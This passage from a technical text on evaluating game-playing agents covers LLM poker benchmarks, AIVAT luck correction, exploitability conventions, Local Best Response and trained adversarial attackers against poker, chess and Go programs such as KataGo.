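An evaluator can also let the agent play against the reference and measure how much it loses overall, instead of valuing each decision. Provost and colleagues did this for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026. The opponent, GTO Wizard AI, approximates an equilibrium strategy and calculates its moves during play. It had beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands against it without a calculator or other tools.

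| Agent | Loss in big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Always fold | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 107.9 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| Always check or call | 241.1 |
| Random play | 284.9 |
| Always bet everything | 380.6 |

GPT-4 lost less than half as much as a trivial agent that played at random, but more than twice as much as one that folded every hand.

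The benchmark's published margin of error is one standard deviation of the overall result for GPT-5.3, but about two for Claude Opus 4.6. With 95% margins for both, GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 ± 6.0 and Claude lost 20.4 ± 8.6, so these results don't show which model is better.

Newer models lost less when Li and colleagues tested them in April and May 2026. Without the hand-written rules from *PokerSkill*, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands to the same opponent, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. A program that followed the rules without a language model also lost 13.2. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost 5.7, much less than the model or the rules alone.

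A match result doesn't show which decisions lost the chips. Provost and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 mistook its full house for a king and a queen that had missed the board completely. Measuring value loss at each decision could show how many chips such errors lose compared with poor strategy.

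### How AIVAT removes luck

Without the adjustment for luck, the benchmark would have been badly misleading. GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning won 29.1 big blinds per hundred hands against GTO Wizard AI, but its adjusted result was a loss of 17.8. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips before the adjustment.

Even very long matches can be inconclusive. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, a huge margin in poker, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

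Burch and colleagues' AIVAT method corrects for luck at each random event. It estimates the value of every possible outcome, then adds the average of those estimates to the player's result and subtracts the estimate for the outcome that occurred. Suppose a quarter of the remaining cards are hearts, and a player will win 8 chips on average if the next card is a heart and nothing otherwise. Before the card appears, the player's position is worth 2 chips.

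| | Heart (1/4) | Any other card (3/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted result | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Correction with accurate estimates (8 and 0) | 2 − 8 = −6 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 |
| Adjusted result | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correction with poor estimates (4 and 0) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Adjusted result | 5 | 1 | 2 |

AIVAT's corrections average zero whatever the estimates are, because the probabilities of the cards are known. AIVAT is therefore unbiased, and an agent can't raise its expected score by playing in a way that suits the method. The quality of the estimates affects only how much luck remains in the score, and accurate estimates remove all of it.

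AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for a player's random choices if that player's strategy is known. In the benchmark, the probabilities that GTO Wizard AI will bet, call or fold with each hand are available, so AIVAT can adjust for times when the program happened to choose an action that helped the language model. It can't do this for the language model's own choices, because their probabilities are unknown.

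AIVAT also averages the result over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held, weighting each by how likely GTO Wizard AI was to have it and play it that way. This works because the language model can't see its opponent's cards, so it would have acted the same way whatever they were.

The benchmark reports these steps separately. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the opponent's possible hands reduced the win from 29.1 to 5.5 big blinds per hundred hands. Good luck with the cards accounted for another 9.6, and good luck with GTO Wizard AI's random choices accounted for 13.8. Subtracting both leaves the loss of 17.8.

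In Burch and colleagues' tests on no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a hand's result from about 26 chips to 8. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluation using AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands.

How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on how well the value estimates fit the play. In Leduc poker, with two equilibrium players and nearly exact estimates, the reduction was 99.8% using only one player's strategy. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the same estimates fitted less well, and the reduction fell to 75%. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that the method becomes more powerful as more of the players' strategies are known.

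Stopping a match whenever the score looks good is unsafe even after removing luck, because repeated checking makes a false win more likely. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) therefore combines the method with stopping rules that allow for continuous checking. It also suggests a useful test of the software, which is that every hand should have the same adjusted score when the values are exact and every decision is corrected.

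### Mistakes that cost nothing against an equilibrium

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that the equilibrium strategy never takes and that loses chips against a perfect opponent, such as folding an unbeatable hand. A frequency mistake is taking too often or too rarely an action that the equilibrium strategy sometimes takes. Agent A in Kuhn poker made only frequency mistakes.

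Frequency mistakes do not lower a player's expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent. If an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both must have the same expected payoff against that opponent, or the player would gain by always choosing the better one. Any other mixture of the two therefore has the same expected payoff.

In the one-bet game from the section on auditing the reference, for example, bluffing with a worthless hand and checking it both earn zero on average against the equilibrium caller. The bettors in the table always bet the best hand and differ only in how often they bluff.

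| Share of worthless hands the bettor bluffs | Total variation distance with worthless hands | Value loss | Winnings against the equilibrium caller | Winnings against the hardest caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Half (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Neither value loss nor a match against the equilibrium caller can distinguish the three bettors, however many hands they play. AIVAT doesn't help, because the expected results are equal. Total variation distance detects the two frequency mistakes, so there is good reason to report it alongside value loss. Real solvers only approximate an equilibrium, so a frequency mistake may show a tiny gain or loss.

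The matches against GTO Wizard AI measure only value mistakes, but Provost and colleagues also found signs of frequency mistakes when they compared the models' opening play with the program's. GPT-5.3 responded to an opening raise by raising again with only its best hands and calling with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold most hands whenever it raised again. The researchers consider the models likely to be highly exploitable, but the match results don't measure exploitability.

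### Adding more opponents

Playing a variety of opponents can reveal some of these mistakes, because an action that loses nothing against an equilibrium strategy may lose heavily against another opponent. It also rewards agents that can exploit weak players. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play one another at two-player no-limit hold'em, for 20,000 hands per pair. The models could adapt during each run of 100 hands, since they received the full history and saw both players' cards after every hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped the second time.

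The results differed sharply from those against GTO Wizard AI. The table shows three models that took part in both tests.

| Model | Result against the pool, per 100 hands | Result against GTO Wizard AI, per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Grok 4 did best of the three against the pool and worst against GTO Wizard AI. The opponents may not fully explain this reversal, because the two tests also used different prompts and stack sizes, and only the pool's players saw earlier hands.

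Grok 4 came third of the ten models in total winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its total depended on large wins in a few pairings, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player. GPT-5.2, which came first, had a winning record against all nine. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish the results of each pairing, so readers can see this difference.

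Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, tested eight language models against several poker programs. In Leduc poker, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two programs trained by reinforcement learning, but lost 22 to a third and 24 to CFR+, the equilibrium solver. GPT-4.1-mini had the best average of the eight models, although GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 chips to CFR+. Each match lasted 100 games, so these differences could be due to luck. If results varied as much as in Burch and colleagues' Leduc games, a 100-game total would have a standard deviation of at least 35 chips.

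A player's average score against a pool depends on which opponents are in it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper earns 0.4 points a round against a pool of ten opponents if six always throw rock, two always throw paper and two always throw scissors. With two rock players and six scissors players instead, the same player loses 0.4 points a round. Adding copies of an existing opponent can also change the ranking without testing anything new.

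Ruoss and colleagues' largest chess network had an online rating of 2895 against humans, at grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Part of the gap may arise because the two groups of players are separate and their ratings are on slightly different scales. Strong players who reviewed the games also noticed that the network often chose unsound but difficult moves. In one game, it sacrificed a piece unjustifiably by Stockfish's evaluation, and its human opponent blundered six moves later. Value loss would count that sacrifice as a mistake, and a program would probably have exploited it.

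Pools made of an agent's earlier versions need particular care. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), a poker agent kept improving against its earlier versions late in training, while its results against Slumbot barely changed. The paper concludes that the network was still getting better, but the agent may also have been learning to beat habits that only its earlier versions had.

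An evaluator should choose a pool of opponents similar to those the agent will meet, publish the result of each pairing, and recalculate the ranking with each opponent left out in turn. Even then, a serious weakness can go unnoticed if no opponent in the pool exploits it.

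## Finding the strategy that beats the agent

An evaluator can calculate or train the opponent that exploits the agent, instead of hoping that a pool includes it. Either method requires only the rules of the game and access to the agent, so the evaluator doesn't need a reference policy.

### Calculating an exact best response

In a small game, a computer can find the best response by going through every line of play:

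1. Fix the agent's strategy.
2. For each card the attacker could hold, list the cards the agent could hold and their probabilities.
3. Follow each line of play. Whenever the agent acts, multiply the probability of each of its possible cards by the probability that it would take that action with that card.
4. At the end of each line, multiply the attacker's winnings against each card by that card's probability, and add up the results.
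5. Work back towards the start. Where the agent acts, add the totals of the branches. Where the attacker acts, keep the action with the highest total.

In step 5, the attacker must choose one action for the whole information set. Choosing separately for each possible hidden card would repeat the strategy fusion error of the bridge programs and overstate how much the attacker can win.

In Kuhn poker, agent A always took the equilibrium's most likely action as first player. Suppose it follows the same rule as second player. It then bets after a check, or calls a bet, only with a king. If the attacker has a jack, the agent is equally likely to have a queen or a king. If the attacker bets, the agent folds a queen and calls with a king, so the attacker's average result is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. If the attacker checks, the agent checks with a queen and wins one chip from the attacker. With a king,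 the agent bets, and the attacker does best to fold, again losing one chip. Betting is therefore better for the attacker. The table gives the attacker's average winnings with each card.

| Attacker's card | Check first | Bet first |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1/2 |
| Queen | 0 | −1/2 |
| King | 1 | 1 |

The best response bluffs with a jack and checks a queen. It wins an average of (−1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas the first player loses 1/18 under perfect play. The agent's exploitability as second player is therefore 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, twice its exploitability of 1/9 as first player.

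### Different conventions for the same agent

Papers combine the two seats in different ways. Let *u*(*p*, *q*) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy *p* and the second uses *q*, and let *v* be the value of the game. Then:

- the exploitability of *p* is *v* − min *u*(*p*, *q*′), taken over all second-player strategies *q*′;
- the exploitability of *q* is max *u*(*p*′, *q*) − *v*, taken over all first-player strategies *p*′;
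- NashConv is the sum of the two, or max *u*(*p*′, *q*) − min *u*(*p*, *q*′).

The value *v* cancels out of NashConv, so an evaluator can calculate NashConv without solving the game. For agent A in both seats, it is 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines exploitability for one strategy in one seat, which would give 1/9 or 2/9, depending on the seat. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players, which gives 1/6, and *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) uses an equivalent formula. The halved figure is what a perfect opponent would win per hand if the players took turns going first. Readers comparing results from two papers need to check both the convention and the unit, since the same agent could appear twice as exploitable in one paper as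 in the other.

### Exact results for five larger games

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) presents software that calculates exact exploitability in five games, each with roughly 6 to 27 million information sets. One is a version of Liar's Dice. In the other four, players place pieces on a three-by-three board without seeing where their opponent has played. Each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

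Rudolph and colleagues used the software to test a common belief about training. Policy-gradient methods train a network to choose an action more often if it earned more than expected. In games with hidden information, two such learners can keep adapting to each other's latest strategy without converging, so researchers developed specialised methods based on algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods had just been run with poor settings.

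They compared three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones (NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD). For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with three training runs each. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times each from new random starting points, because the best results in the first round might have been due to luck. The two rounds took 7,000 runs in total.

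The specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, PSRO was rarely competitive, and ESCHER never was. The entropy coefficient, which controls how much an agent is rewarded for randomising, had a particularly large effect on the generic methods. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Earlier studies may therefore have underrated the generic methods by using the defaults.

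The researchers acknowledge that their comparison has limits. They tuned methods that they expected to lose, tested only one version of each, and stopped training after 10 million steps, when all of them may still have been improving. Four of the five games are also very similar. But other researchers can now rerun the comparison using the same measure, exact exploitability. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used this measure in mid-sized games, where the exploitability of its modified policy-gradient method was at least 15% lower than that of PPO, PPG and MMD.

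Exact exploitability can also show which part of an agent causes a weakness. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and selected the programs by their results in play. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The researchers' explanation is that a worst-case opponent can deceive a program that makes such guesses.

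### Local Best Response

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute the best counter-strategy exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an approximate attack, Local Best Response (LBR). LBR searches only one action ahead, but it uses the agent's action probabilities for every hand the agent might hold.

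1. At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of cards the agent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the agent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the agent would take that action with it, and rescales the results to add up to one.
3. It estimates the profit from each of its own possible actions. It allows for an immediate fold by the agent but otherwise assumes that nobody bets again.
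4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, or folds if no estimate is above zero.

Suppose the pot contains *P* chips, calling costs *c*, and LBR has a chance *W* of winning if nobody bets again. Its estimate for calling is

*WP* − (1 − *W*)*c*.

If it raises by *a* chips, let *F* be the probability that the agent folds and *W*′ the chance of beating the hands that stay in. The estimate for raising is

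*FP* + (1 − *F*)(*W*′(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *W*′)(*c* + *a*)).

For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no bet to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning, so checking is worth 4 chips. If LBR bets 10, the agent folds half its hands, and LBR beats the rest 30% of the time. Betting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips, so LBR bets.

LBR plays many hands this way, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The bound holds even though LBR's assumption about later betting is wrong, because no legal strategy can win more on average than the best response.

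Lisý and Bowling tested bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. The winning margin in every match among the top three that year was less than 2.4 big blinds per hundred hands. (The paper uses thousandths of a big blind per hand, so its figures are ten times larger.) The table shows how many big blinds LBR won per hundred hands with different sets of allowed actions. In rounds where LBR wasn't choosing its actions, it always checked or called.

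| Actions LBR could choose | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Bot that doesn't group cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, every round | 72 | 52 | 41 | −42 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 385 | 402 | 260 | −54 |
| 56 bet sizes, every round | 57 | 76 | 243 | 161 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 468 | 376 | 330 | 240 |

Allowing for sampling error, LBR's best result against each competition bot was a win of more than 318 big blinds per hundred hands. A player who folds every hand loses only 75 big blinds per hundred hands in forced bets, so a perfect opponent would make these bots lose more than four times that amount. The bots had looked almost equally good in matches because none of their opponents could exploit them.

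The results also show that most of the loss came from grouping different hands together, not from unfamiliar bet sizes. LBR won 260 to 402 big blinds using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the bots' own solvers had nearly always included. Lisý and Bowling could not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, before their deadline. They expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had replaced its mixed choices with single actions to save disk space.

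Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the margin as too small to be statistically significant. LBR's best result was 402 against Slumbot and 330 against Act1, and Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable of the competition bots they tested. That ranking is plausible but not certain, because both figures are lower bounds on exploitability and a better attack might find a larger weakness in Act1.

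### How LBR's settings change the result

Giving LBR more options can make it win less. Against Hyperborean, LBR won 57 big blinds per hundred hands when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, and 468 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to use them. LBR is greedy, so it often bets heavily before it has learned much about the agent's cards, or makes the agent fold while the pot is still small.

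The best response to an agent that calls every bet is to wait until all the cards are out, then bet everything if it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR earned 34 when it could bet in every round, 49 when it could bet only in the last two, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last. When it could only fold or call, it earned nothing. An evaluator who tried only the fold-or-call setting could have concluded that this agent was unexploitable, even though it is one of the worst possible players.

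The last bot in the table treated every hand separately but had learned only pot-sized and all-in bets. When LBR used the same bets, it lost 53.6 big blinds per hundred hands. A full best response in that restricted game won 9, so LBR had missed a weakness. When LBR could use other sizes in the last two rounds, it won 240, because the bot treated each unfamiliar bet as the most similar one it had learned. With only a few extra sizes, LBR won 185.

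### When an attack fails

Moravčík and colleagues used LBR to test DeepStack, a program that recalculates its strategy at each decision and doesn't group its own cards when it acts. LBR lost at least 35 big blinds per hundred hands with every set of actions they tried. These included the 56 bet sizes that had revealed weaknesses in the bot with ungrouped cards, and one aimed at the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on a neural network's estimates.

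The researchers' summary table lists the lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability as zero, noting that LBR found no positive bound. Exploitability can't be negative, so this bound adds no information. The researchers explain that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older bots, or finding its weaknesses takes an attacker that looks further ahead. The failed attack still shows that DeepStack lacks the flaws that LBR is good at finding.

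The researchers also proved that DeepStack's exploitability becomes small if its value estimates are accurate and it does enough calculation at each decision. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested, which considered only a few bet sizes so that it could play at human speed. That version beat 33 professional players by an average of 48.6 big blinds per hundred hands after correction for luck. This is strong evidence of its skill against people, but the players had no access to its probabilities and most played fewer than 3,000 hands.

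### Training an attacker

LBR uses assumptions specific to poker. A more general approach is to train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that combines a neural network with a search several moves ahead. When cards are hidden, the attacker uses the agent's own probabilities to infer which cards the agent is likely to hold.

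They first tried the method on agents with known exploitability. In Leduc poker, the trained attacker found 86% of the possible winnings against a random player. In a version of two-player hold'em with few bet sizes, it found 99% against a random player, while LBR found 65%. Against a player who always calls, LBR found 99% and the trained attacker found 69%. LBR does well there because it assumes there will be no further betting, which is true of that opponent. Beating a random player requires planning several actions ahead. Using both attacks and keeping the larger result gives a better bound than either alone.

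A match can badly understate an agent's weakness. An agent they trained on Leduc poker with A2C, another policy-gradient method, lost 0.72 chips a game to a near-perfect equilibrium strategy, but best responses would have won an average of 2.39 chips a game against it. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acted at random.

Training an attacker takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, calculating an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while the learned version took 150 seconds. For chess and Go, the researchers used 68 specialised processors for a day, so they recommend the method only where the exact calculation is impossible.

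The amount of training an attacker needs is itself informative. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their own version of AlphaZero at Go, they always found a winning strategy, but the attacker had to train much longer when AlphaZero searched more before each move. At chess, the attacker beat a version saved early in AlphaZero's training but failed against later ones. The researchers think the attacker never won a game against these and so had nothing to learn from. Winning strategies almost certainly existed, because the agent couldn't beat the higher levels of Stockfish.

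The Go result also depended on the scoring rules. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and AlphaZero then passed, which ended the game. Human players would have removed the attacker's hopelessly surrounded stones and given AlphaZero the win. The software counted those stones as alive, so the attacker won. Evaluators should read some of the winning games before deciding what kind of weakness they have found.

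*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic by training an attacker against each one. Agents that were closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against their attackers. Part of that gap could be due to how well each training run went, because the study trained only one attacker per agent. The study also found that closer imitation didn't directly lead to stronger play.

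### Beating the strongest Go programs

Trained attackers have also exposed a serious weakness in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an attacker that gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, so the weakness wasn't just due to too little search.

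*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo but loses easily to amateurs. Amateurs stand no chance against KataGo in normal play, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A ranking based on ordinary opponents would have put KataGo far ahead without revealing its weakness against the attacker.

The weakness didn't depend on unusual scoring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. It would therefore be risky to use such a program as a reference without testing it first. An agent that matched KataGo's every choice would get a perfect agreement score but lose to the same attack.

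KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training a new attacker and then a new defender, and replacing the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. Newly trained attackers could still beat all three. An attacker that formed a larger, more oblong ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

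The added training did help, since the attacker won less often than it had against the undefended program. But a developer who tested the new version only against the old attackers would have overestimated the improvement. An evaluator should train the attacker again after each attempted fix.

### Where the worst case is a poor guide

In games with no hidden information, such as chess and Go, exploitability hardly distinguishes good agents from bad ones. If an agent never randomises and makes one losing mistake that an opponent can force, the best response wins every game. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one such flaw is therefore exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The effort needed to find the winning strategy is a more useful measure for these games.

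A more exploitable agent can earn more against weak opponents, as agent A did in Kuhn poker. LBR uses the agent's probabilities for every hidden card. Real opponents rarely see these, and they may not play long enough to learn the agent's tendencies.

With more than two players, low exploitability no longer guarantees a good result, because two opponents can change their strategies together. Evaluators can still measure how much a single attacker wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports this measurement for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version of the game, a separate attacker trained for each seat against two fixed copies of Solly. The attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against more fully trained versions of Solly. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound and leaves open how much two cooperating attackers could win.

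Worst-case tests make little sense for cooperative tasks. If two robots have to carry a table together, the worst possible partner never lifts, and every agent fails equally. A more useful test pairs the agent with a range of competent partners that have different habits.

All these measures also assume that the agent's strategy stays fixed. *Student of Games* (2021) explains that this may not be true of a program that searches during play, because earlier searches can affect later choices. It therefore estimates a minimum and maximum exploitability for its own agent, and treats the result as accurate only when the two are close. The same problem arises when an agent learns from its opponent during a match. An attack that works in the first hundred hands may fail in the next hundred, so the evaluator should specify whether the agent's memory resets between games.

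### What to report

The size of a worst-case result depends on the attacker, so a report should describe the attacker as carefully as the agent:

- Access: whether the attacker knows the agent's probabilities for every hidden hand, can only query the agent in chosen situations, or sees only its play.
- Budget: how much computing time and how many practice games the attacker had, how many training runs there were, and how long the agent could think per move.
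- Action set: which actions and bet sizes the attacker could use, in which rounds, and under what scoring rules.
- Learning curve: how the attacker's results changed during training, and whether they were still improving at the end.
- Convention: whether the figure covers one seat, adds both seats or averages them, and in what unit.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with very large numbers of agents, is a good example. It trained three attackers with different learning methods and reported the best result. Training took 200 rounds, and the attackers' results changed by less than 1% over the last 50. The paper calls the best result "estimated exploitability" and explains that it is a lower bound.

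A flat learning curve doesn't prove that the attacker has found the best strategy, because an attacker that never wins, like the one in the chess experiment, can also have a flat curve. Evaluators should therefore run the same attack on an agent with a known weakness, as Timbers and colleagues did. If the attacker exploits most of that weakness, its failure against another agent is more convincing.

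Choosing the best of several attackers also selects for luck, so the chosen attacker's score may exceed the agent's true exploitability. To avoid this, the evaluator should choose the attacker first and then measure its winnings in new games. If the attacker doesn't win, the report should list what it tried and how long it trained, and state that the agent's exploitability is unknown.
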